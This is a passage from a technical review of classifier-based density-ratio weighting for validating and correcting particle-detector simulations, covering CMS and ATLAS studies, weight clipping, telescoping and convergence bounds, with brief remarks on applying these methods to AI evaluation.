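The weights reflect the classifier's errors as well as the generator's. If the generator is wrong by 1% and the classifier by 2%, most of the spread in the weights comes from the classifier. Das and colleagues expect a classifier to be accurate to 0.1%, which would be good enough to test both normalising flows, with errors of about 1%, and GANs, with errors of about 10%.

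That accuracy depends on the amount of data. With N examples of each kind in a region, the ratio of the two counts has a relative random error of about √(2/N). A region with a tenth of the 100,000 training jets has 10,000 of each kind, so the error is 1.4%. Reaching 0.1% by counting alone would take two million of each kind. A network can do better where the ratio changes smoothly, because it also learns from neighbouring regions, but this helps less when a fault is confined to a small region.

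Das and colleagues trained a classifier on two Geant4 samples of pion showers that differed only by chance. As training went on, the weights spread further from 1, as if the samples were different, while the AUC on the test showers stayed at 0.5. A broad weight distribution can therefore be a false alarm, and a good AUC does not rule this out. The calibration curve did show that the classifier had learned noise. Training a classifier on two reference samples is a useful control because it shows how much spread to expect when there is no difference.

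### Tests that use the whole density ratio

Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, provide the formal comparison that was missing from the dispute about the AUC. Their classifier estimates f(x) = log(q(x)/p(x)), which is minus the logarithm of the weight. For samples of equal size, they combine its values into

t = 2 Σ f(x) over the surrogate − 2 Σ (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference.

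This is an estimate of the likelihood ratio, the most powerful statistic for choosing between two known distributions. A large t means that the surrogate sample is much more probable under q than under p. They compute t on the classifier's training data, so overfitting inflates it. To allow for this, they run the whole procedure on 1,000 or 10,000 pairs of reference samples and set the threshold from the results.

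They then distorted the reference in seven ways and looked for the smallest distortion that each test could detect. The likelihood-ratio test usually ranked first or second among tests that included Fréchet and kernel distances. In one example with 20 variables and 20,000 events per sample, it detected a weakening of the correlations about a third as large as the smallest the Fréchet distance could detect, and about a twentieth as large as the smallest the kernel distance could detect. A test that averages over single-variable histograms did not detect the weakening at all.

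On jets described by three overall properties, the likelihood-ratio test was up to 100 times as sensitive as its competitors. Its advantage was smaller on jets described by 90 numbers for their individual particles. These results support the view that the ratio contains more information than the AUC. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) also cites studies in which likelihood-ratio tests were more sensitive than a classifier's accuracy or AUC. But the test was much slower, taking about 4 to 6 seconds per evaluation, while the fastest alternatives took a small fraction of a second. Its null hypothesis is still that there is no difference, so passing the test does not certify a generator.

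Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, conclude that validation should measure how large the remaining differences are and where they lie, not only test whether any exist. They recommend combining physics checks, overall distances and classifier weights. *Prompting Particle Physics* (2026) treats the AUCs it reports as lower bounds, because a stronger classifier or more events could raise them.

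*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) warns that a classifier can reach very high accuracy by exploiting a small difference, and that its result does not rank models. The second point seems too strong, since most of the CaloChallenge rankings agreed well, but SuperCalo's fall from fourth to ninth place gives it some support.

Density ratios are limited because they do not take into account how far apart values are. Suppose one simulator always gives an energy of 50.0 GeV and another always gives 50.1 GeV. A classifier separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, although the error may be harmless. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, is only 0.1 GeV. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) favors distances of this kind. It advises against classifiers partly because it is hard to see which features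 they rely on.

Researchers can at least partly answer that last complaint. *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL* (2026) compares a statistical shower model with data from a crystal calorimeter and reports AUCs of 0.597 and 0.624 for two sets of features. It uses SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's decision among its inputs, to find which features distinguished the model from the data. The classifier relied mainly on the energy in the first two layers and at the centre of the calorimeter, so those are the parts of the model to improve.

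The classifier's inputs also determine whether it tests the generator's response to each particle or only the overall mix of showers. A generator might give low-energy electrons the showers of high-energy ones, and vice versa. If both kinds are equally common, the overall mix is still correct, and a classifier can detect the swap only if it receives the incoming energy along with the showers. The CaloChallenge classifiers received this energy, and *Prompting Particle Physics* gives its classifier the inputs of each event for the same purpose.

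## Applying learned weights to a different input distribution

A fast detector simulation can differ from the full one because it starts from a different mix of particles or because it responds differently to the same particles. Physicists often want to correct only the response. They learn weights on a sample simulated both ways, then apply them to samples at other energies that would take too long to simulate fully. Weights learned from measured outcomes alone depend on both the mix and the response, so they become invalid when the mix changes.

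### Marginal, joint and conditional ratios

Let z be the input, meaning the true particles that enter the detector, and let x be the measured outcome. A classifier that receives only x estimates the marginal ratio, in which the inputs are averaged out:

p(x)/q(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz / ∫ q(x|z) q(z) dz.

A classifier that receives both x and z estimates the joint ratio, p(x, z)/q(x, z). The conditional ratio, p(x|z)/q(x|z), compares the two simulators' responses to the same input. Since p(x, z) = p(x|z) p(z), it equals the joint ratio divided by the input ratio:

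p(x|z)/q(x|z) = [p(x, z)/q(x, z)] / [p(z)/q(z)].

One can therefore train a classifier on inputs and outcomes together and a second on inputs alone, then divide the first classifier's odds by the second's.

For example, suppose particles have either low or high energy and the detector gives either a low or a high reading. Both simulators give 10% of low-energy particles a high reading. The full simulator gives 90% of high-energy particles a high reading, but the fast simulator does so for only 60%. The table shows the share of high readings in a training sample and in a new sample with fewer high-energy particles.

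| | Training sample (50% high-energy) | New sample (10% high-energy) |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 50% | 18% |
| Fast simulation, unweighted | 35% | 15% |
| Fast simulation, marginal weights | 50% | 25% |
| Fast simulation, conditional weights | 50% | 18% |

The marginal weight of a high reading is 0.5/0.35, or 1.43. This is right for the training sample, where high-energy particles cause six out of seven of the fast simulator's high readings. In the new sample, low-energy particles cause 60% of its high readings. The fast simulator already modeled those particles correctly, but the weights increase their high readings too. The error in the overall rate of high readings grows from 3 percentage points to 7.

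The conditional weights are 1 for every low-energy particle. For high-energy particles, they are 1.5 for a high reading and 0.25 for a low one. They work for any mix of the two energies.

Joint weights would work here only because both training samples have the same inputs. If the fast training sample had contained 10% high-energy particles instead of 50%, the joint weights would include an extra factor of 5 for each high-energy particle. This factor is unrelated to the detector and would distort the inputs of any new sample.

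Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler (2022), in *Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics*, found the same failure with real simulators. They corrected the combined mass of two jets in a fast simulation to match a full Geant4 simulation of CMS. Instead of weighting events, they moved each mass to the mass of the same rank in the full simulation. The correction worked by construction on the ordinary jets used to learn it. When they reweighted the same events to imitate a heavy particle with a mass of 2.8 TeV, the correction overshot. The corrected distribution was closer to the full simulation than the uncorrected one, but the agreement was still poor.

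### Three data sets and two ways to combine them

Nachman and Thaler (2021), in *Neural Conditional Reweighting*, developed a way to learn the conditional ratio and tested when it is worth the extra effort. As far as they knew, all earlier classifier-based reweighting had been marginal. They considered physicists who want events from a precise generator, processed by a precise detector simulator, but have only the following data sets.

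| Data set | Generator | Detector simulator |
|---|---|---|
| I | Coarse | Precise |
| II | Coarse | Coarse |
| III | Precise | Coarse |
| Target | Precise | Precise |

Data set I already has the right detector response, so one option is to reweight its particles to match those from the precise generator. Nachman and Thaler call this marginal reweighting because the classifier compares only the particles, not the detector's readings. These weights act on the inputs, unlike those in the two-energy example, which acted on the readings.

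The other option starts from data set III, which already has the right particles. Comparing I with II gives the conditional ratio of the two detector simulators, which is then applied to III. One could also learn this ratio directly from I and III, but their inputs differ, which makes the weights larger and less reliable. Data set II avoids this because it has the same inputs as I.

Nachman and Thaler also learned the conditional ratio with a single classifier. Each training example contains one outcome and two inputs, z from the surrogate and z′ from the reference. The outcome was generated from z′ in one class and from z in the other. The input pairs have the same distribution in both classes, so the inputs alone can't distinguish the classes, and the best classifier's odds are p(x|z′)/q(x|z). Setting z′ equal to z then gives the conditional ratio. This worked only slightly better than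 training two classifiers and dividing their estimates.

### Overlap, extrapolation and a gap

The first tests use one million events per data set, half of them for training. Each input is a single number, and the detector adds a random error to it. Both the input and the error are drawn from normal distributions. The table gives their means and standard deviations.

| | Overlapping inputs | Inputs far apart | Inputs with a gap |
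|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse generator | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 1.5, with nothing between 1.5 and 2 |
| Precise generator | 0.1, 1.5 | 2, 0.5 | 0.3, 1.8 |
| Precise simulator's error | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.3 | 0, 0.5 |
| Coarse simulator's error | −0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| More accurate method | Marginal, slightly | Conditional | Conditional at the gap, marginal far from it |

In repeated trials, Nachman and Thaler found that marginal and conditional reweighting both reproduced the target when the inputs overlapped, but marginal reweighting was more precise, especially in the tails. They expected this difference because the conditional ratio involves more variables and is harder to learn.

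In the second test, the two generators' means are four standard deviations apart. Marginal reweighting worked only for inputs below about 1, which make up about 2% of the target. Half of the target lies above 2, but only about 16 of half a million events from the coarse generator would fall there, and each would need a weight of about 3,000 or more. Conditional reweighting matched the target for both the inputs and the readings, although the match for the inputs was nearly automatic because data set III already has the right inputs.

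The match for the readings is more surprising, because the network had almost no training data there. Nachman and Thaler attribute it to the similarity of the two detector simulators, which made the correction nearly constant. The formula for the two bell curves gives an exact weight of 1.33 for a reading equal to the true value and 0.28 for a reading 0.8 away. The correction therefore varies, but most weights are fairly close to 1. It also has the same form at every input, because it depends only on the difference between the reading and the true value.

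Data set III also needed little correction. Its unweighted readings have the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.64, compared with 0.58 in the target, so a network that learned nothing and gave every event a weight of 1 would have come close. Marginal weights learned on the readings of I and II would have been worse than no weights, moving the mean from 2 to 1.66.

The test therefore provides little evidence about extrapolation when the response changes with the input. Suppose the precise simulator included an effect that the coarse one lacked, such as readings that stop rising for inputs above 1.5. About 0.1% of the training inputs are that large, compared with 84% of the new ones. The network would extend the correction it had learned at lower values, and nothing in the training data would show that this was wrong. Nachman and Thaler call for careful validation whenever a correction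 extrapolates.

The third test is better evidence for the method, because the coarse simulator's error was both shifted and too narrow. About 8% of the target's inputs fall in the gap. Marginal reweighting could not reproduce those inputs, because data set I has no events there to weight. Conditional reweighting worked across the whole range, because the network could learn the response on both sides of the gap and interpolate. However, the true correction was again the same at every input.

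### Jets with a missing energy range

Nachman and Thaler then applied the method to simulated jets. Data set I combined the generator Pythia 6 with a full Geant4 simulation of CMS. Data sets II and III combined Pythia 8 with Delphes, a fast simulator. They generated the jets in three ranges of collision momentum: 1 to 1.4 TeV, 1.4 to 1.8 TeV, and above 1.8 TeV. They removed the middle range from data sets I and II to create a gap. Each remaining range had 10,000 jets per data set.

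Marginal reweighting failed near the gap, as it had with the bell curves. Conditional reweighting produced a smooth distribution that was closer to the target, and its weights were closer to 1.

This test is less conclusive than the others because there was no fully simulated Pythia 8 sample to use as the target. Nachman and Thaler made a substitute by applying marginal reweighting to a larger sample without the gap. They also corrected only one quantity, the jet's sideways momentum, and judged the agreement from plots. The example makes it plausible that full simulation at a few energies, or for a few masses of a hypothetical particle, could be extended to the values in between, but it doesn't show how accurate the result would be.

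### Correcting CMS showers to match real ones

In these tests, the reference was another simulation, so the true inputs were known. *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* instead uses real collisions from 2022 as the reference and the full Geant4 simulation as the surrogate. That simulation also has flaws, such as not correctly describing all the material in front of the calorimeter or all the radiation damage. Nobody knows the true energy of a particle in a real collision, so CMS has to condition on measured quantities. For these showers, the measured energy is usually within a few percent of the true energy.

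CMS wanted to correct an identification score that separates electrons and photons produced directly in a collision from those that come from decays inside jets. It selected collisions in which a Z boson decays into two electrons. One electron had to meet strict requirements, and the study used the shower from the other so that these requirements did not bias the shower's shape. This gave about 10 million real showers and 19 million simulated ones. CMS used 60% for training, 10% for tuning and 30% for the final comparison.

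CMS trained the classifiers in two stages:

1. The first classifier received only the shower's sideways momentum, its two angles, and the energy density of the event, which rises with the number of simultaneous collisions. Its weights made the simulated mix of these four quantities match the real one.
2. The second classifier compared the real showers with the weighted simulated ones. It received the same four quantities along with up to 13 features of the shower, such as its width and the amount of energy nearby.

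After the first stage, the input ratio is close to 1, so the joint ratio that the second classifier learns is approximately the conditional ratio. Only the second set of weights is meant for new samples.

CMS compared these weights with a normalising flow that changes the features themselves. The flow method comes from *One flow to correct them all* (2024). A single flow learns to turn both real and simulated showers into Gaussian noise, with a switch that indicates which kind it is processing. It corrects a simulated shower by turning it into noise with the switch set to "simulation", then turning that noise back into a shower with the switch set to "data".

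The table compares the identification score in real and simulated showers. "Before" means after the first stage only. The Wasserstein distance is on a normalised scale and multiplied by 100.

| Detector region | χ²/ndf: before, weights, flow | Wasserstein distance: before, weights, flow |
|---|---|---|
| Barrel | 284, 9.1, 13 | 8.9, 0.56, 0.48 |
| Endcap, positive side | 94, 0.48, 7.0 | 10, 0.22, 1.4 |
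| Endcap, negative side | 81, 1.1, 4.5 | 9.1, 0.55, 0.77 |

Both methods removed most of the disagreement. The χ²/ndf values favour the weights partly because weighting increases the simulation's statistical errors, which makes any remaining difference look less significant. The Wasserstein distance does not depend directly on these errors, and by that measure the weights were better in the endcaps and the flow was slightly better in the barrel. A similar distance for the shower features taken together gave the opposite ranking, so neither method was clearly more accurate overall.

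### Where the CMS weights fell short

The weights could not correct two features that measure energy in the hadron calorimeter, which lies behind the electromagnetic one. In the barrel, their χ²/ndf values were 6,302 and 8,141 before the correction. Matching them would have required weights extreme enough to sharply reduce the effective sample size, so CMS left both features out of the second classifier, and they stayed almost as wrong as before. CMS could accept this because the identification score depends little on them. The flow reduced the two values to 14 and 13, because it can move showers into regions where the simulation has few. The mismatch also helped CMS find incorrectly modelled noise thresholds, which it fixed in the next version of the simulation.

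The second set of weights should leave the distributions of momentum, angles and energy density unchanged, but it shifted them by a few percent, even though CMS had added a training term that penalises such changes. CMS advises physicists to check for these shifts in each analysis and to add an uncertainty if they matter. The flow avoids the problem because it never changes the four quantities.

Another difficulty was that the weights fluctuated at the edges of an inactive region of the detector. In September 2022, a cooling problem disabled about 7% of the channels in one endcap. The simulation includes the resulting hole, but its edges do not line up exactly with the real ones. Excluding the area with sharp cuts did not help much, although the effect on the overall result was negligible.

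CMS also capped every weight at 100 to protect the effective sample size.

The flow can produce impossible values, though this happened to only 0.015% of showers for the one feature that CMS gives as an example. It also requires recomputing the identification score from the changed features, whereas a weight applies to the whole event.

CMS tested the range of the corrections by dividing the final test showers into 12 groups by momentum, and then doing the same for each of the other three quantities. It compared the 30%, 50% and 70% points of the identification score in each group, and both methods agreed well with the data in every group. This is evidence that the corrections are conditional, as intended. But all these showers came from the same kind of event as the training showers.

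In *Measurements of inclusive and differential Higgs boson production cross sections* (2025), CMS trained a flow on electrons and used it to correct photons. It then checked the correction on photons from a separate process, in which a Z boson decays into two muons and a photon, and found that data and simulation agreed within the uncertainties. This directly tests transfer from one kind of particle to another, although agreement shows only that no difference was detected. The published study of the weights has no comparable test.

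### When a correction carries over

Suppose a new sample has inputs distributed as p_new(z). Applying conditional weights to its fast simulation gives

∫ [p(x|z)/q(x|z)] q(x|z) p_new(z) dz = ∫ p(x|z) p_new(z) dz,

which is what the full simulation would have produced. This requires both simulators to respond to each input in the new sample as they did in training. It also requires the new inputs to lie where the training samples had enough events to learn the ratio, and the fast simulator to be able to produce every outcome that the full one can.

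Gambhir and colleagues call the first condition a universal detector response. *Moment Unfolding* (2024) points out that all unfolding methods, which infer the true particles from measured ones, assume this condition when they apply a simulated response to real data. Whether it holds depends on what z includes.

Suppose the fast simulator detects 90% of both pions and kaons, while the full simulator detects 90% of pions but only 70% of kaons. A correction that depends only on momentum is learned on a sample with 80% pions, where the full simulator detects 86% of all particles. In a new sample with the same momenta but only 50% pions, the corrected detection rate is still 86%, although the full simulator would detect 80%.

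Medical statisticians state this condition precisely for applying a trial's results to a different population. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) requires adjusting only for the variables that both differ between the two populations and affect the outcome. The new population must also lie within the range of the trial population.

In particle physics, a particle's type affects the detector's response, but the detector often cannot measure it. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *A fully differential charged-particle phase-space measurement of Z+jets production*, used classifier weights to unfold the momentum and direction of every charged particle in an event, about 150 numbers on average. The result still depends on the simulated proportions of pions, kaons and protons, which cannot be read from the data. ATLAS changed these proportions to match a different generator, repeated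 the analysis, and counted the difference as an uncertainty. It then did the same with the other generator's whole simulation, to include hidden variables it had not thought of.

The problem is easier to see with fewer variables. *Analysis-ready Generative Unfolding* reweighted jets from one generator to match another in a few particle-level quantities. The measured quantities still differed, although both samples had gone through the same detector simulation. CMS similarly warns that its shower weights are guaranteed to be valid only for simulations with the same generator settings, because other settings can change the radiation around a shower without changing the shower's momentum or direction. By the same reasoning, correcting an AI evaluation using only the topic of each conversation could fail when users start to phrase their requests differently.

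The second condition is easier to check, because physicists can count how many training events lie near the new inputs. CMS recommends applying its corrections only within the range of the training data. ATLAS tested a region where its simulation was sparse but not empty, with only about a tenth as many predicted events as the target contained. The unfolded result agreed with the target (p = 0.863), which shows only that any remaining error was small compared with the uncertainties. ATLAS also tells users of the measurement to choose bins with an effective sample size of at least 5,000 events each.

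## Density-ratio estimates when the two distributions are far apart

The weights that CMS learned for its simulated top quarks all lay between 0.8 and 1.2, because the two samples were similar. If the surrogate is a poor imitation of the reference, some weights become very large. Averages then depend mostly on a few events, and the weights themselves are hard to estimate with a classifier.

### Two bell curves

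Let the surrogate q be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reference p have the same shape but mean d. The weight is

w(x) = exp(−(x − d)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(dx − d²/2).

The weights average 1 over the surrogate, so for a large sample of n events the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about n/E[w²], where E is the average over the surrogate. The average of exp(2dx) over a standard normal distribution is exp(2d²), which gives

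E[w²] = exp(−d²) × exp(2d²) = exp(d²), and hence n_eff ≈ n × exp(−d²).

The best AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the probability that a random reference event exceeds a random surrogate event, since their difference is normal with mean d and variance 2.

| Distance d | Best AUC | Effective size of 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 77,900 |
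| 1 | 0.76 | 36,800 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1,830 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 12 |

At d = 3, reweighting 100,000 surrogate events gives about as much precision as 12 reference events. Anyone who trained a classifier for this task already has more reference events than that and could average them instead. With 1,000 reference events and 100,000 surrogate events, reweighting stops being worthwhile once d reaches about 2.1, unless the reference events lack the measurement of interest.

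These numbers are specific to bell curves. If the reference is instead spread evenly over one tenth of the surrogate's range, the best AUC is 0.95. The surrogate events in that tenth all have equal weight, so the effective size is 10% of the sample. For bell curves with the same AUC, it would be about 0.5%.

The effective size computed from a sample can also be far too high. Most of the average of w² comes from events near x = 2d, which is x = 6 when d = 3, but the largest of 100,000 surrogate events is typically only about 4.3. The largest weights are therefore missing from the sum, and the formula would typically give an effective size of around 150 instead of 12.

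In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) trained a small neural network on the same pair of curves, with 10,000 events of each kind. At d = 2, its weights gave an effective sample size of 4.3% of the sample, while the true figure is 1.8%. They conclude that the network underestimated the largest weights. But much of the gap may come from the limited sample size, since even exact weights would typically give about 3.5% with 10,000 events.

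A large effective sample size doesn't prove that the weights are good either. Enabe and Provasi also ran two standard kernel methods at default settings on census and bank-marketing data. Both methods gave nearly every record a weight close to 1, so their effective sample sizes were about 97% even though they corrected almost nothing.

### Many small differences

A distance of 3 sounds extreme, but it can build up from differences too small to notice. Suppose each event has 100 independent features, and the reference mean is 0.3 standard deviations higher in every one. The event's weight is the product of 100 weights, so the averages of w² multiply:

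exp(0.3²)¹⁰⁰ = exp(100 × 0.09) = exp(9).

This is the same as d = 3. A single feature would have an AUC of only 0.58, and reweighting by it would reduce the effective sample size by 9%, but reweighting by all 100 features reduces it by 99.99%.

Correlations between features change the total. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the same shifts would give d = 0.42, because the features would mostly repeat each other. Other patterns of correlation can make d larger.

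The formula suggests that weighting whole transcripts will rarely work in AI evaluation. A language model writes text in tokens, each about the size of a short word, and the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. The density ratio between two sources of text is therefore also a product, with one factor per token. If each of 1,000 tokens raised the average of w² by 0.9%, the effective size would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000. Embeddings, the lists of numbers with which neural networks represent a text, have the same problem. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 1,000 independent coordinates gives a d of 3.2.

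The best remedy may be to use fewer features. If a score depends on only one of the 100 features, weights for that feature alone give the correct average, with a 9% loss. With real transcripts, it is hard to know which features a score depends on.

### What more data can cure

Enabe and Provasi split the error of a weighted average into two parts. For a score f and an estimated weight ŵ,

true average − weighted average = E[(w − ŵ) f] + (E[ŵ f] − sample average of ŵ f).

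The first part comes from wrong weights and the second from the limited number of surrogate events, so generating more surrogate events for the average reduces only the second.

**Large true weights** affect the second part even if the classifier is perfect. More surrogate events help, but the number required grows very quickly with d. An effective size of 1,000 requires about 55,000 events at d = 2, 8 million at d = 3 and 9 billion at d = 4.

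**Saturation** happens when the classifier separates the samples so easily that its output is almost 0 or 1 for most events. For a reference event at x = 4.5 when d = 3, the true weight is about 8,100 and the best output is 0.9999. If the classifier doubled this weight, its loss on the event would fall only from 0.00012 to 0.00006, so the event does little to correct the weight during training. Surrogate events in the same region would correct it, but only about one in 300,000 lies above 4.5, compared with 7% of reference events. Adding training data therefore fixes the problem very slowly.

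Small calibration errors near 1 cause large errors in the weight, because the weight is the odds. An output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.995 gives 199. To tell which is correct, one has to count the surrogate events among held-out examples with such outputs. With 1,000 of these examples, the expected counts are 10 and 5, so the correction is still rough, though more held-out data improve it. The same error near 0 hardly matters, since it only changes the weight from about 0.01 to 0.005.

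**Overfitting** can produce large weights even if the distributions are identical. By Cover's theorem on linear separability, a linear classifier with 100 features can perfectly separate 100 examples from each distribution slightly more than half the time, even if the labels are random. When it does, the training loss keeps falling as the classifier's odds grow without limit. More training data fixes this, and stopping early helps. In the bell-curve test at d = 0.5, Enabe and Provasi found that the weights' root-mean-square error was lowest, at about 0.065, after 200 of 2,000 training steps. By the end it was 0.127, about a quarter of the spread of the true weights. Yet the final weights still averaged 1 and reproduced the reference's mean and average square to within random error, so closure tests on those quantities would have passed.

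**Missing support** is the only cause that more data cannot fix, because the surrogate never produces some of the events in the reference. In a finite sample, very low probability under the surrogate looks the same as missing support. At d = 3, for example, about 9% of the reference lies above the largest of 100,000 surrogate events, but the surrogate can produce such values, so a much larger sample would eventually help.

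### Clipping the weights

The simplest remedy is to lower every weight above a chosen cap c to c, then rescale all the weights so that they again average 1. CMS used a cap of 100 for its shower weights. Capping introduces a bias that remains however many events one generates, because the reweighted events follow a different distribution from the reference.

The table shows the result for bell curves with d = 2 and exact weights. The reference has a mean of 2, and 15.9% of it lies above 3.

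| Cap | Effective size of 100,000 events | Weighted mean | Weighted share above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,830 | 2.00 | 15.9% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1.90 | 11.6% |
| 20 | 10,900 | 1.69 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 21,700 | 1.41 | 1.1% |
| All weights 1 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.1% |

Capping the weights at 20 makes the effective sample size six times as large and moves the mean by only 15%, but it loses four fifths of the events above 3. If those events are the failures an evaluation should count, the clipped estimate leaves out most of them.

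It is possible to bound this bias if one leaves out the last step and does not rescale the weights. For a score between 0 and 1, the clipped average is then never above the true one. The true average exceeds it by at most the total weight that clipping removed, so

E[min(w, c) f] ≤ true average ≤ E[min(w, c) f] + 1 − E[min(w, c)].

With a cap of 20, the removed weight is 18%, and the share above 3 must lie between 2.7% and 21%. This range is wide but contains the true value of 15.9%. The bound doesn't account for sampling error, and it holds only if the weights below the cap are right.

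A related method, tempering, raises each weight to a power β below 1. For the bell curves, the rescaled weight is exactly the weight for a reference with mean βd, so β = 0.5 corrects half of the shift. Enabe and Provasi recommend tempering only as an aid during training, because tempering the final weights would give the wrong distribution.

### The relative density ratio

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid estimating a huge ratio directly. They use the relative density ratio, an idea they take from Yamada and colleagues, which compares the reference with a mixture of the two distributions. If a fraction α of the mixture comes from the reference,

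r_α(x) = p(x) / (α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x)) = w / (αw + 1 − α).

The relative ratio's denominator is at least αp, so the ratio never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.1, it lies between 0 and 10 even where w is infinite.

1. Estimate r_α from examples of both distributions.
2. Set negative estimates to zero, and cap the estimate slightly below 1/α.
3. Convert it back with w = (1 − α) r_α / (1 − α r_α).

The third step, converting the relative ratio back into a weight, brings back the original difficulty. With α = 0.1, a relative ratio of 9 gives a weight of 81, while 9.5 gives 171, so an error of less than 6% in the relative ratio more than doubles the weight. For α = 0.5, the relative ratio is exactly twice the output C of a classifier trained on equal samples, and the weight is C/(1 − C). An ordinary classifier therefore already estimates a bounded relative ratio, and the difficulty arises when its output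 is converted into odds.

One can also skip the conversion and use r_α itself as the weight. But r_α reweights the mixture to match the reference, so the weighted sample has to include reference examples with known scores. Its effective size is at least α times the total, which is the number of reference examples in the mixture, so in the worst case the surrogate examples add nothing. Applying r_α to surrogate examples alone works like a soft cap on the weights, with a similar bias.

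### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Telescoping replaces one hard comparison with several easy ones. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann proposed it in 2020 for distributions too far apart to compare in a single step. One chooses intermediate distributions m₁, m₂ and so on between q and p, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the estimated ratios:

p/q = (m₁/q) × (m₂/m₁) × … × (p/m_K).

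The intermediate densities cancel when the ratios between neighbouring distributions are multiplied together. For example, five intermediate bell curves with means of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 could bridge the gap from d = 0 to d = 3. Each of the six classifiers would then separate two neighbouring curves with an AUC of only 0.64, so its output should not saturate.

The errors multiply as well. If each of the six ratios is 5% too high, the product is 34% too high. The method also requires samples from every intermediate distribution. These are easy to make for bell curves, but it is less clear what lies halfway between a simulated conversation and a real one. Pooling the two data sets in different proportions doesn't solve this. If the surrogate supplies a fraction 1 − α of the pool, the ratio of the pool to the surrogate is 1 − α + αw, so the first step would still contain the huge weights.

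Telescoping addresses saturation but leaves the true weights unchanged, including the large ones that clipping limits. Even if all six classifiers were perfect, the effective sample size at d = 3 would still be 12 out of 100,000.

### Recent theory

Recent papers prove results about learned density ratios under weaker assumptions than earlier work, but none gives a usable bound on the error of a ratio learned from 100,000 examples.

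Liu and colleagues come closest to the problem of huge weights. They assume that the inputs lie in a bounded range, that the relative ratio is smooth, and that the average of wᵐ over the surrogate is finite for some m above 2. With n examples from each side, their bound on the root-mean-square error of the weights is proportional to n^(−a), where

a = ι/(2ι + 1) × (1 − 4/m)

and ι, which is at least 1/2, measures smoothness. The bound shrinks only if m is above 4. For ι = 1 and weights with all averages finite, a approaches 1/3, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

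The constants are a bigger obstacle than the rate. The theorem applies only above a minimum sample size, which at 95% confidence and with favourable constants is about 82,000 examples per side for ι = 1 and 1.2 million for ι = 1/2. The bound also includes the square root of the average of wᵐ. For bell curves with d = 1, cut off far out in the tails to keep the range bounded, this term alone keeps the bound above 80 with 100,000 examples and ι = 1, while setting every weight to 1 would give an error of only 1.3.

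*Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) studies the case in which the mix of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not. The method needs only inputs from the reference, not outcomes. Assuming that the ratio is bounded, Liu and Guo obtain a convergence rate of n^(−ι/(2ι + 2)), which is n^(−1/4) for ι = 1.

Enabe and Provasi provide an actual number. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error rate of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. With weights capped at c and t surrogate examples, it has the form

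reference error ≤ weighted surrogate error + bias + c √((KL + log(1/δ) + log t + 2)/(2t − 1)).

KL measures how far the distribution of predictors has moved from one chosen beforehand, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Even with KL = 0, 95% confidence and 100,000 examples, the last term is 0.045 for a cap of 5, 0.18 for a cap of 20 and 0.91 for a cap of 100. So the bound is informative only if the cap is low, and a low cap can cause a large bias. This bias is the effect of wrong weights, and nobody can compute it without knowing the true ratio. Enabe and Provasi used the true ratio when they tested the bound on bell curves, and the bound held in more than 99% of trials.

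They then tried it on real data with a cap of 5, without adding the unknown bias. One task was to predict whether a bank's marketing calls in later months would succeed, and five were to predict incomes in one US state from data on another. The bound held in every run on three of the tasks, but in only 40%, 30% and 0% of runs on the others. These were the tasks where the share of positive outcomes changed most, by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points. Enabe and Provasi conclude that the outcomes no longer depended on the inputs in the same way, so weights based on inputs alone could not correct them. That is plausible, but a new mix of inputs can also change the share of positive outcomes, so the change does not prove it. Clipping may also have contributed to the failures.

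Bordino and Berrett offer a way to test whether the ratio depends only on chosen inputs.

1. On part of the data, estimate the density ratio of the inputs alone.
2. On the rest, shuffle the labels "surrogate" and "reference" many times. An ordinary permutation test makes all shuffles equally likely, but this one favours shuffles that label examples with a large ratio as "reference".
3. Measure the distance between the two labelled samples for the real labels and for each shuffle. An unusually large distance for the real labels is evidence that the outcomes respond differently to the same inputs.

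If the input ratio is known exactly, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed. In a related trial, Bordino and Berrett estimated a ratio by logistic regression and got false alarms 52% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, with 100 training examples per sample. With 2,000 the rate was still 14%, probably because the regression assumed the wrong form for the ratio. A more flexible method lowered the rate to 6.5%.

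Using six measurements of each diamond as inputs, the full procedure detected an artificial change in diamond prices 15% of the time with 200 examples and about 72% of the time with 2,000.

More features make the test much weaker. For bounded ratios, the smallest detectable difference shrinks as n^(−2s/(4s + k)), where n is the sample size, s measures smoothness and k is the number of features. With s = 2, halving that difference takes about five times as much data if there is one feature and about 130 million times as much if there are 100.

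## Correcting scores from learned simulators and automatic graders

Evaluating an AI system often requires only one number, such as the share of its answers that are correct. Correcting that number is easier than making a whole surrogate resemble the reference, which can require weights that nobody can estimate well. Machine-learning researchers have corrected such numbers with classifier weights, as physicists do, and by comparing, on the same cases, easily obtained scores with ones that are harder to obtain.

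### Weighting runs of a learned simulator

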